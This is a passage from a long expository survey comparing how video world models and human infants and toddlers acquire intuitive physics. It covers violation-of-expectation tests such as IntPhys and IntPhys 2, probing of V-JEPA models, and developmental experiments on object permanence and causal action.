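Both video models did much better on simulated clips. Further training on real slides, using objects and surfaces that weren't in the test, raised the friction scores to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for DynamiCrafter. Much of the information was therefore present in the features, but the small network had learned to extract it in a way that didn't carry over to real video. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because a method that doubled every coefficient of friction would still score 1.

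### Which properties a world model keeps

These small networks learned from the true values. A world model learns only to predict, so it may not keep a property that its training data reveal. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PokeWorld, a flat simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes, but its appearance doesn't.

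They first trained networks to estimate each property directly, to check how much information about it the recordings contain. They then trained small action-conditioned JEPAs and tried to read the same properties from the models' internal states with a linear map. The scores below are R² for stretches of recording that include contact. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Property | Direct estimate, images and actions | Direct estimate, adding touch and finger motion | World model, images and actions | World model that also receives and predicts touch and finger motion |
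|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Drag | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stiffness | −0.03 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

In PokeWorld, drag can be estimated without poking the object, because a gliding object slows at a rate that doesn't depend on its mass. On free glides, the direct estimate from images alone reached 0.99. The scores in the table are low because contact stretches contain little gliding. Mass can be estimated only if something hits or pushes the object. The finger also supplies the missing unit of mass, since its own mass is constant and the network is given the commanded force. Stiffness barely alters the motion and mainly affects the height and length of the force peak, so estimating it required a touch sensor.

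Every model in the study received the actions as input, so the experiment can't show whether a model could learn as much by only watching the finger move.

Giving a world model touch data wasn't enough to make it retain information about stiffness. A model that received touch but predicted only its own descriptions of future frames scored −0.01, while one that had to predict touch without receiving it scored 0.43. Tan and colleagues explain that encoding a property lowers the training error only if the property changes the average value of something the model must predict. On recordings from a real robot, current contact force was readable (R² of 0.88) only when the model both received and predicted force. With images alone, R² was below zero.

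Even a readable property may have little influence on the predictions. In one version, extra training targets raised the readability of mass at the start of a push from 0.10 to 0.48. But the predicted effect of the push varied with mass only about a quarter as strongly as the true effect, and the prediction was no more accurate. In the same version, drag was almost perfectly readable on glides, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Training a new output network directly on the difference between pushing and not pushing cut its error from 0.34 to 0.19. This training requires paired simulator runs like those in *Do-JEPA*.

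These models were small, with about five million parameters, and Tan and colleagues say larger ones may keep more.

### Scenes that look the same

*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov et al., 2026) uses simulated scenes in which the physics changes but the appearance stays nearly the same. A ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of wooden or steel blocks, a wall of jelly, or a cup of liquid. A robot arm pushes a freestanding wall or pours a liquid that may flow like water or honey.

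The team tested three kinds of model. One was GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images. They showed it four still pictures of the ramp and asked what would happen. When the prompt gave little detail, GPT-5.5 sometimes predicted that the ball would miss its target. When the prompt described the release and the collision, it usually named the relevant effects but often missed the outcome. For example, one jelly wall toppled forward because the ball struck it below its centre of mass, but GPT-5.5 often predicted that the wall would deform or slide. The cup of water tipped over and spilled, but GPT-5.5 often answered only that this might happen.

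Thorpe and colleagues count that last answer as a failure, which seems harsh. Whether a cup tips depends on the masses and the friction, which a picture and a short description don't determine. "It might" is therefore a reasonable answer, and the researchers themselves ask models that can't predict a single outcome to give a justified range.

The second model, LTX-2, is a video generator with about 19 billion parameters. It received the first frame and a prompt describing the ball knocking over the cup and spilling the water. In the video it generated, neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly after contact, and the water behaved inconsistently. In the case with two jelly walls, the contact between the objects was also wrong.

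The third was V-JEPA 2-AC, which planned pushes against the wall. The team replayed its plans in a physics simulator. A push high on the wall produced roughly the intended movement but did not reliably match the reference. The plan also did not adapt reliably when the wall's material was changed to concrete. The model learned about actions from footage of a real arm, so some of these failures may be due to unfamiliar simulated images.

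The evidence for the generator and the planner is mostly rows of frames beside the simulator's version, without success rates, so it shows how these models can fail but not how often.

### Building a model for each question

Thorpe and colleagues propose starting from the question an agent needs to answer and building the simplest physical model that can answer it. If the question is where to release the ball so that the cup stays upright, the model must include the ball's mass, the release height and the amount of liquid, but not the cup's colour. The builder must then estimate or bound the hidden quantities, choose equations, and return an answer in a useful form, such as a range of safe heights.

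One example is a robot that has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid. It first makes a fixed test pour. A search program then simulates the same pour with many different viscosities and compares each simulation with the test pour by how fast the receiving glass fills, how much liquid stays behind, how much spills and when the first liquid arrives. The robot uses the best-matching viscosity to decide how long to keep the glass tilted. In the demonstration, the unknown liquid was also simulated, so the search started with the right equations and only had to find the viscosity. The method also depends on the test pour, which is an intervention.

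The weak point is choosing the model automatically. Thorpe and colleagues assign this job to an "orchestrator", which would pick variables and equations from a library, check whether the evidence can fix the hidden values, and request more information if it can't. They call building one the central open problem. It is hard because two closed boxes can look the same but need different models. If a box holds books, the equations for a solid object are enough, but if it holds an open bucket of water, the model must include sloshing. The orchestrator would have to include water among the possible contents before it could test for it.

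### Steel is usually heavy

When a measurement is impossible, a model can rely on what similar objects are usually like. It could learn from many filmed collisions that objects that look like steel move less when hit than objects that look like wood. Text or labels could add typical weights in kilograms.

Zhan and colleagues asked several language models that accept video which of two liquids was thicker. GPT-4o scored 0.99 on real clips but only about 0.6 on simulated ones, and chance is 0.5. Zhan and colleagues think such models rely more on recognising the type of liquid than on how it moves.

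Li and colleagues tested this reliance in late 2025. Given a video and one known quantity, GPT-5.1 scored 56 out of 100 on a set of motion questions. It scored 39 without the video, and GPT-5 did better without the video than with it. The team then multiplied the known quantity by factors from 0.001 to 700, which should have changed every answer by the same factor. GPT-5.1's score fell to 15 because its answers stayed close to ordinary sizes and speeds.

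Newer models may measure motion better, but that doesn't help them tell whether a motionless steel drum is full. If 90% of such drums on film are full, a model that has learned to predict "full" will be right nine times out of ten in similar places. The 90% describes the drums that people happened to film, so the same model will nearly always be wrong in a yard that stores identical-looking empty drums. A robot can use the 90% figure to prepare for a heavy load, but its first push should be gentle enough for an empty drum.

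## What do infants and video models reveal when shown impossible events?

A steel drum can't pass through a wall whether it is full or empty, so nobody has to weigh it to know this. A learner could plausibly pick this up from video alone, since no unedited video shows an exception. One way to test whether it has is to show it an event in which an object does something impossible. Developmental psychologists devised this method, called violation of expectation, for infants too young to answer questions or search for things. Engineers now use it on video models.

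### The rotating screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they just saw hidden under it. He concluded that hidden objects do not exist for them. But getting the toy takes two coordinated actions, so the infants might know where it is but be unable to carry out the search. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, designed a test that requires infants only to look.

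Twenty-one infants, with an average age of five months and 12 days, each sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They watched it until they got bored, a process called habituation. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the trials stopped once looking time had fallen by half, after about seven trials.

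The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box weren't there, and then returned to show the box standing intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it. Two observers who couldn't see the events recorded how long the infant looked.

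The infants looked longer at the full swing in all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004), even though they had already grown tired of that movement. If they had forgotten the box, the shorter swing should have interested them more because it was new. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and that a solid screen can't pass through it.

Infants might simply enjoy watching a full swing more, so the team showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box off to one side, where it blocked neither. These infants had no significant overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair.

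### What infants expect, and when

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. The four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, and so did the three-and-a-half-month-olds who had habituated quickly.

Other experiments tested solidity together with continuity, the expectation that objects move along unbroken paths. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes one that Spelke and colleagues ran in 1992 with four-month-olds. An experimenter held a ball over a gap in a raised surface, hid the gap behind a screen and dropped the ball. When the screen came away, the ball lay on the floor below. Infants looked longer at this result when the ball was too big for the gap. Spelke's group found no sign that four-month-olds expect an unsupported ball to keep falling.

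Infants' expectations about support develop in steps. At about three months, they expect a box to fall if it loses all contact with a platform, but they aren't surprised when a box stays up with only its edge on the platform until about six and a half months. Seven-month-olds looked longer when a ball sped up while rolling uphill, and five-month-olds did not. Roughly, then, infants understand permanence, continuity and solidity by three to five months, support between three and seven months, and the effects of gravity on motion last. These ages are upper limits, since an infant may have an expectation before any experiment detects it.

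According to the core-knowledge hypothesis, infants can do this so early because they are born with systems for representing objects, or develop them soon after birth. The main alternative is that they learn from what they see and touch, which fits well with their gradual improvement on support events. Early success doesn't rule out learning, because a five-month-old has already spent well over a thousand hours awake. The word "innate" is also ambiguous, because an infant could have innate learning machinery without innate content, such as a built-in concept of an object. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction.

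### Does longer looking mean surprise?

Infants sometimes look longer at a familiar event than at a new one if they aren't yet tired of it. In the rotating-screen experiment, the impossible event contained the familiar movement, so a preference for the familiar could produce the same result as surprise. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested this with 36 infants. Each infant was habituated to one of three events: a full swing of the screen with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. All the infants then saw those three events and a short swing with no block. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times depended on which features were new or familiar, and could be explained without assuming that infants knew about the hidden block.

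This weakens the original experiment but doesn't overturn it. Infants in the 1985 control group had also habituated to the full swing, and they showed only a brief preference for it. The case for early object knowledge now depends more on agreement between different set-ups, such as the screen and the falling ball, than on either alone.

Social looking may distinguish a broken expectation from novelty better than looking time does. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, gave six-month-olds either an openly new object or one that an experimenter had secretly swapped in. Looking time rose equally in both cases, but social looking increased more after the secret swap. The processes behind longer looking are still unsettled, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes them as "hotly debated".

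### Measuring surprise in a model

A video model has no gaze to time, so researchers use its prediction error. The model receives the first few frames of a clip and predicts a description of the next few. The encoder then computes the description of the frames that really followed. For a window that starts at time t, the surprise is

S(t) = ‖predicted description − actual description‖,

where the bars mean the sum (or average) of the absolute differences. The window slides along the film, and the film's score is usually the average of S(t). The model passes a pair if the impossible film scores higher than the possible one, so guessing gives 50%.

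In 2022, Piloto and colleagues used this method to test PLATO, a model that learned physical expectations from video. PLATO represented each scene as separate objects and relied on masks marking where each object was. Its success therefore left open whether a model could learn the same expectations without having the objects marked for it.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, which has no such masks and was trained only on natural video. The largest version passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage.

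To break down the results by property, the team trained five smaller V-JEPA models and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the untrained networks' accuracy in brackets. "No gain" means no statistically significant advantage over the untrained networks, and a dash means the comparison did not cover the property.

| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
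|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 86 (51) | 71 (54) | 72 (53) |
| Continuity | 86 (51) | 65 (55) | – |
| Constant shape | 84 (52) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98 (58) | – |
| Gravity | – | 75 (55) | no gain |
| Inertia | – | 62 (54) | – |
| Solidity | – | no gain | no gain |
| Constant colour | – | no gain | – |
| Collision | – | no gain | – |

V-JEPA's results don't match the order in which infants develop. Infants expect solidity within their first five months, but V-JEPA failed on solidity and did best on support. Its failures on InfLevel-lab are hard to interpret because the gravity and solidity videos require remembering an earlier clip, and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that low frame rates and a shortage of collisions in the training video also contributed.

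The choice of training video mattered more than the amount. Models trained on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance on IntPhys, while those trained on tutorial videos did best. Accuracy stayed above 70% on every IntPhys property even when the tutorials were cut from about 15 years of footage to 128 hours. The computation stayed fixed, so the model saw those 128 hours many times. A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by only about five points.

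Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. At most, their experiment shows that one machine can pass some of the tests without it, not how infants pass them. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) later found a shortcut in IntPhys that lets a method that doesn't model physics pass nearly all the pairs. On a rebuilt version without the shortcut, the best score from prediction error alone was 70.8%. V-JEPA may not have used the shortcut, but its 98% on IntPhys is no longer good evidence of physical knowledge.

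### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) has more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It uses sets of four films. In one set, a ball rolls down a path and either bounces back or rolls straight on, with one pair of films showing a brick on the path and the other pair showing no brick. The ball can bounce back only if the brick is there, and can roll straight on only if it isn't. A model that always has a higher error for bounces will therefore get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, and score 50%.

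The table shows the percentage correct on the original IntPhys and on the main and held-out parts of IntPhys 2.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

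V-JEPA 2's held-out score amounts to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The predictive models also had an easier task than people, since they only had to rank the two films in a pair, while people judged one film at a time. The main scores come from each model's best settings. V-JEPA 2's scores on individual properties ranged from 46% for solidity with a fixed camera to 75% for continuity with a moving one, but these subsets are small.

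Prediction-error scores had not improved much by late 2026, when Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that their own world model still scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. They also introduced IntPhys-X, a benchmark in which models match sounds to silent films, for example by counting drum strikes. On the tasks that need no earlier example, their encoder averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99% across the benchmark.

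A model may contain more physical information than its prediction error shows. Researchers look for it by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal representations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every model's probe scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that compares moments in time, but only 41% with a linear probe, so the result depends heavily on the probe. These probes also learn from videos labelled possible or impossible, whereas infants receive no such labels.

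### Surprise at the wrong thing

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) used the logic of the four-film design to find out what V-JEPA 2's prediction error responds to. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stopping at platform height or continuing down. The ball can physically stop only on the platform and continue only through the opening.

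Across 256 versions of the scene, stopping produced the higher average error in both cases. V-JEPA 2's errors therefore suggested an understanding of physics when the ball was over the opening but a misunderstanding when it was over the platform, so a benchmark that included only the opening would have given the model a good score. A simpler explanation is that a sudden stop is harder to predict than continued motion, whatever is underneath.

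Hristov and colleagues also tried classifying a film as impossible whenever the error exceeded a fixed level. This rule wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible films, including every film of a ball stopping normally on the platform. In a separate test on films of colliding and sliding objects, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's error, even though the physics was the same. Repeating one frame usually raised the error.

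A model can rank a pair of films correctly because of errors in the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible in 150 pairs of films, then measured a partly trained V-JEPA's error there. Using the whole picture, the model ranked 66 pairs correctly, but in 19 of those the marked region alone gave the opposite ranking. In another 24 pairs, the marked region gave the correct ranking, but errors in the rest of the picture outweighed it.

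### Training on what infants see

Internet video is edited and mostly filmed from a distance, so perhaps models need a child's view. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. These scores are all too close to chance to show which kind of video is best.

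Xu and Cai trained a model on BabyView, a larger collection of about 868 hours of head-camera video. The finished model stayed near 50% on Physical Concepts, the benchmark introduced with PLATO. On the original IntPhys, it scored in the mid-50s (percent) when they measured error only around the violation.

Neither result shows that infants must have innate knowledge of objects. Aw and colleagues estimate that 868 hours is about three months of waking life. The SAYCam recordings begin at six months, when the children were already older than the infants in the rotating-screen experiment. A camera also leaves out touch and the child's own movements. Su and colleagues suggest that data on actions and motion may be what is missing.

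Aw and colleagues had more success with BabyView by using a model that fills in missing patches of the next frame, like the counterfactual world models of Venkatesh and colleagues. They tested it on short clips of a hand moving one or two objects, such as pulling away the lower of two stacked objects. The model was given the starting frame and the hand's final position, and had to predict the rest. It was right nearly 100% of the time in most categories, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same footage did much worse. A version of their model trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed similarly on most of their tasks.

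This shows that a few hundred hours of a child's view can teach a network a good deal about how objects move with a hand. But a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, so the model only had to do better than assuming nothing moved. The benchmark also leaves out hidden objects and differences in mass, so it doesn't test whether the model has the expectations that the rotating screen was designed to detect.

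### What a pass shows

When a model passes, it has ranked a possible film above an impossible one. For a model that assigns probabilities, this means

p(possible ending | past frames) > p(impossible ending | past frames).

Both sides are forecasts of what a camera will record. Neither contains do(action), so even a perfect score is knowledge of what is observed.

The two carts described earlier produce identical films, so a model trained on films of one would give any cart film the same surprise score as a model trained on films of the other. No violation test could therefore show whether a model had learned what the lever does.

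Knowing what is impossible is still useful to a planner. Solid objects don't pass through each other, whoever pushes them, so a robot arm can reject any plan in which the box ends up inside a wall. But most of the arm's decisions are between possible outcomes. A gentle push might leave the box short of its target, and a hard one might send it off the table. A violation test doesn't show whether a model can predict which push leads to which result. Similarly, an infant's longer look at an impossible event doesn't show that the infant could use the same knowledge to find a hidden toy.

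A more relevant test is possible for models that take actions as input. Hristov and colleagues kept the video of an outcome the same but changed the action given to three such models. Prediction error rose in all three, so their predictions did depend on the action, although changing an object's colour also raised the error.

Another version shows a change that no action could cause. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports higher surprise when an object jumps to a new place than when nothing unusual happens. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares such jumps with harmless colour changes. In a simulated pair of rooms, LeWorldModel's surprise at a jump was only 1.3 times its surprise at a colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for Fork-JEPA, a model trained to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point.

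V-JEPA can't be given these tests because it has no action input. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that it "predicts the future only as an observer" and suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

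## When do children turn what they have watched into action?

A two-year-old can watch an event, learn to predict how it ends, and then try to make it happen. V-JEPA can only watch and predict. Psychologists can therefore study toddlers to test whether good prediction leads to useful action by itself, and they find that it often doesn't.

Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, built a small stage with a purple block on a track. The block slid, apparently by itself, until it touched a second block, the base. An orange wire ran from the base to a toy plane, which lit up and spun when the blocks touched. Children saw this four times. On a fifth run the plane stayed still, so the experimenters could check whether the child looked up at it in expectation. After one more ordinary run, the experimenter slid the block to the child and asked, "Can you make the toy go?"

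Eighteen preschoolers, averaging 47 months old, and 18 toddlers, averaging 24 months, took part. Sixteen in each group looked up at the plane on the fifth run, so both age groups had learned to expect it to spin. Ten of those 16 preschoolers then pushed the block to the base within a minute, but none of the toddlers did. The experimenter next slid the block almost to the base and handed it back, and the other six preschoolers and 14 of the toddlers completed the movement. A child who expected the push to work would then look up at the plane. Fourteen of the 16 preschoolers looked up, but none of the 14 toddlers did.

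The toddlers had been happy to bang the block and slide it around. When the experimenters later showed them that it could start the plane, they all used it to do so repeatedly, so they weren't afraid to touch the block or uninterested in the plane. The failed fifth run hadn't discouraged them either, since only one toddler in 15 pushed the block unprompted in a second experiment without that run.

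### What really moved the plane

The block had no effect on the plane. A hidden assistant moved the block with a lever and started the plane with a button. The assistant was a confounder, and a child pushing the block could not have started the plane. The toddlers who did not expect their own push to start it were right, though probably by accident.

The preschoolers still did the more useful thing by pushing the block. As Bonawitz and colleagues point out, a child does not have to believe that a push will work, because by pushing she can find out whether the block starts the plane or something unseen moves both.

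Rats may grasp part of this distinction. In an experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues (2006), which Bonawitz and colleagues describe, rats learned that a light went with both a tone and food. They then expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they had set it off themselves by pressing a lever, as if they knew that their own action was not evidence about the light. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. If it is right, the rats avoided the mistake that Ortega and colleagues found in imitators that treat their own choices as evidence. By 2009, no study had found an animal taking the further step of inventing a new action after only watching.

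### What got toddlers to act

Bonawitz and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The middle column of the table shows how many children pushed the block without a prompt. The last column shows how many looked for the effect after pushing, whether or not they had needed the prompt.

| What the children saw or heard | Pushed unprompted | Looked for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers: block moves by itself | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
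| Toddlers: block moves by itself | 0 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Toddlers: the same, without the failed run | 1 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| Toddlers: a hand moves the block until the last run | 12 of 18 | 13 of 16 |
| Toddlers: a hand moves the block only on the last run | 8 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| Toddlers: the plane is fixed directly to the base | 10 of 18 | 11 of 16 |
| Toddlers: "the block can make it go", then "make it go" | 12 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
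| Toddlers: "the block can make it go", then "turn on the toy" | 9 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
| Toddlers: "See the block? Here it goes!" | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The most surprising result is in the row where a hand appeared only on the last run. The plane failed to start on that run, so these toddlers never saw a hand make it spin. They had learned only that a person might move the block, but that was enough for nine of the 16 to look for the effect of their own push.

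Toddlers made similar predictions whether or not a hand moved the block. After a series of runs in which a hand moved it, 15 of 18 expected the plane to spin the first time the block moved by itself. After a series of runs without a hand, 15 of 18 expected the plane to spin the first time a hand appeared. They could therefore extend a prediction from one mover to another, but when the effect had to travel down the wire and nobody described it in causal words, they rarely applied the prediction to their own actions unless they had seen someone act.

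In the last row, neutral words drew attention to the block, and more than a third of the toddlers pushed it to the base, but only one looked up. An observer who counted pushes would have credited the others with knowledge they didn't show. Anyone who judges a robot by its movements could make the same mistake.

These groups are small, and Bonawitz and colleagues ran the experiments separately, without randomly assigning children to them. The results were less stark when a team that included one of the original researchers later repeated the basic version. Seven of 18 toddlers pushed unprompted, and five of 15 looked for the effect. The true rate for a block that moves by itself is therefore probably low but above zero.

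### Hard to do, or hard to see as a cause?

Perhaps the toddlers understood the connection but had trouble acting on it. Bonawitz, Horowitz and colleagues set out two versions of this idea in *The Block Makes It Go*. Planning a movement may make it harder for toddlers to recall what they know, or acting may require firmer knowledge than looking does. In either case, a test that requires only looking should reveal that they understand the connection.

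In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) ran such tests with 248 toddlers. A screen now hid the end of the track, so nobody could see whether the block reached the base. In the final trial, the plane either spun or stayed still. The experimenter then removed the screen to show that the block was either touching the base or had stopped short of it. A toddler who thinks the block starts the plane should look longer if the plane spins without contact or stays still despite contact.

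The pattern appeared in toddlers who had seen the block come out from behind a barrier, already moving, but not in those who had seen it start from rest by itself. The first group seem to have assumed that someone behind the barrier had pushed it. This would explain why, in a second experiment, a hand revealed there held toddlers' attention for 10 seconds when the block had come out already moving, compared with 17.6 seconds when it had started by itself in full view. The pattern also appeared when toddlers heard "The block can make it go", but not when they heard "Here's my block".

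This is good evidence that movement wasn't the main obstacle, though the key interaction in the first experiment was only just significant (p = 0.044). Attention may still play some part. Toddlers who heard the causal sentence looked longer overall (7.7 seconds against 4.4), so the sentence may have held their interest as well as identifying the cause. Poor memory is a less likely explanation, since nearly all the toddlers in these experiments had looked up for the plane when it failed to start.

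The remaining possibility is that two-year-olds don't connect predicting with intervening. *Giving the Giggles* (Muentener, Friel and Schulz, 2012) tested this by replacing the plane with a puppet that laughed and wiggled when the block touched the base. The block still moved by itself and nobody used causal language. This time, all 15 toddlers who pushed the block looked up for the puppet's laugh.

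Excitement about the puppet doesn't explain the perfect score. A third group met the laughing puppet before each run of the plane show, and only six of 15 looked for the plane after their push. A fourth group saw the puppet laugh while it was blindfolded behind a wall and couldn't see the block, and only five of 15 looked for the laugh. The toddlers seem to have reasoned that a puppet can laugh at something it sees from a distance.

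On this evidence, two-year-olds can turn a prediction into an action, but they try it with only a few kinds of event, including those that involve a laugh or direct contact. In a 2004 experiment by Thompson and Russell, even 14-month-olds pushed a cloth to move a toy after seeing the cloth apparently move it by itself. Two-year-olds usually don't try when the effect travels invisibly down a wire. It is still unclear why they do try after seeing a hand on the block, since that doesn't show them how the wire works.

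### Toddlers who act on what they watched

Other experiments show that two-year-olds can learn causes by watching, even when cause and effect don't touch and no one uses causal language. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik had an adult place two objects on a box, one at a time. A machine 30 cm away released a marble four times out of six for one object and twice out of six for the other. When the toddlers could choose, 23 of 32 placed the more effective object on the box, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

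Toddlers could have chosen by counting successes in the first experiment, but not in the second, where both objects worked four times. One needed six tries and the other 12, and 22 of 32 toddlers chose the more reliable one. The experiment doesn't rule out that they were avoiding the object with more failures (eight against two).

These results fit with those of Bonawitz and colleagues, because here an adult performed the actions. The toddlers had also placed two different warm-up objects on the box themselves, one of which always released a marble and one of which never did, so they knew before the test that their own actions could work the machine. The adult followed a fixed schedule, so her choices couldn't depend on anything hidden about the objects. People in internet video rarely follow such a schedule, and their choices may depend on things the viewer can't see.

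In *Learning to make things happen*, Waismeyer and Meltzoff (2017) later found that infants could learn a physical cause without visible contact and a social cause by watching two other people. Effects that happened only some of the time were the hardest to learn.

Toddlers can also guess at a cause they have never seen paired with its effect. Muentener and Schulz (2014), in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, showed two-year-olds a box with a light, connected by a rod to a button. The light flashed by itself for one group and just after the experimenter touched the box for the other. A screen hid the button during the flash, and no child ever saw a button press followed by a light.

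The experimenter later pressed the button while the light was out of view, then revealed everything and asked the child to turn on the light. Thirteen of 16 toddlers went to the button first if the flash had been unexplained, compared with six of 16 if the touch had explained it. In another version, the children saw no button press and heard no request. Thirteen of 16 touched the button within 30 seconds if the flash had been unexplained, compared with six of 16 if it had been explained, although most tried the box first.

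A learner that tracked only which events occur together would have had no reason to prefer the button. The toddlers must have relied on something from before the experiment, such as experience with light switches or an expectation that a flash has a cause. The result shows only that they thought the button was worth trying, not that they believed it had caused the first flash.

Neither watching nor practice is always enough for children to learn to use a tool. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* reports that infants under 18 months don't learn to use a new tool from an ordinary demonstration. This may be because two demonstrations are too few, or because the infant doesn't know what the adult is trying to do. Yet the same studies suggest that watching someone use a rake to bring a toy within reach may help infants more than handling the rake themselves.

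### Expectations before the first reach

If causal ideas came only from one's own actions, babies too young to reach for things shouldn't have them. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) tested this prediction with 152 three-month-olds. The babies watched videos of a woman reaching over a barrier to a ball, which lit up when she touched it. Then the barrier disappeared, and she reached either straight for the ball or along the same arc as before, even though the arc was no longer necessary.

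The babies looked at the detour for 15.4 seconds on average and at the direct reach for 12.4. A control group that had seen the same arc with the barrier behind the ball, out of the way, looked slightly longer at the direct reach. The preference for the detour also disappeared when the hand stopped 2 cm short of the ball and the ball lit up half a second later. In a repeat with 52 new babies, those who saw the hand touch the ball looked at the detour for 12.2 seconds and the direct reach for 7.8, while those who saw no contact looked for 11.4 and 12.9 seconds.

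So babies are somewhat sensitive to people as causes before they can grasp anything. That helps the case for passive learning, but Liu and colleagues can't say whether the babies learned this by watching or were born predisposed to it. The babies also only had to look, which is far short of choosing a push.

Earlier studies gave three-month-olds "sticky mittens", covered in Velcro, so that batting at a soft toy picked it up. After a few minutes of this, babies treated another person's reach as aimed at a particular toy, while untrained babies did not. This suggests that acting teaches something that watching doesn't. But, as Liu and colleagues note, the effect appeared only when the other person wore the same mittens and reached for the same toys. In another respect, it went beyond what the babies had practised, because they also responded to needless detours even though their training had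 involved no barriers.

Liu and colleagues think the mittens may help by turning a complicated grasp into something the babies already understood, a simple event in which touching has an effect. The mittens may also have made untrained babies look less capable than they are. When an actor picked up a ball with a bare hand, untrained babies looked longer at the detour (9.7 seconds against 8.0). Across studies, this preference grew as more of the hand became visible, though that comparison was exploratory. Whether the mittens improve reaching is also uncertain, since Williams, Corbetta and Guan (2015) found no advantage for sticky mittens over plain ones.

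A fairer comparison of doing with watching pairs each baby who practises an action with one who only watches that practice. *Shifting goals* (Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2015) did this with actions that take more than one step. The watchers saw more well-executed actions than their partners produced, but as a group they did not get better at understanding other people's actions, so the number of examples they saw was not what held them back.

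### Looking in the right place

In the experiment by Spelke and colleagues, four-month-olds looked longer when a dropped ball seemed to have passed through a solid surface. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) gave two-year-olds a similar problem, but asked them to find the ball after it fell behind a screen that hid a solid shelf. The children mostly searched below the shelf, where the ball couldn't be.

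Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall showed above the panel, so the right door was the one beside the wall. Most three-year-olds chose the right door more often than chance, but younger children generally didn't. Two-year-olds can easily open a door, so clumsiness can't explain the younger children's errors.

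Memory and attention are more plausible explanations for children's errors here than in the plane experiments, because the child has to keep track of a hidden ball and remember that the visible piece of wall continues down behind the panel. Butler, Berthier and Clifton (2002) let children see the ball pass between the doors, which helped those aged two and a half much more than two-year-olds.

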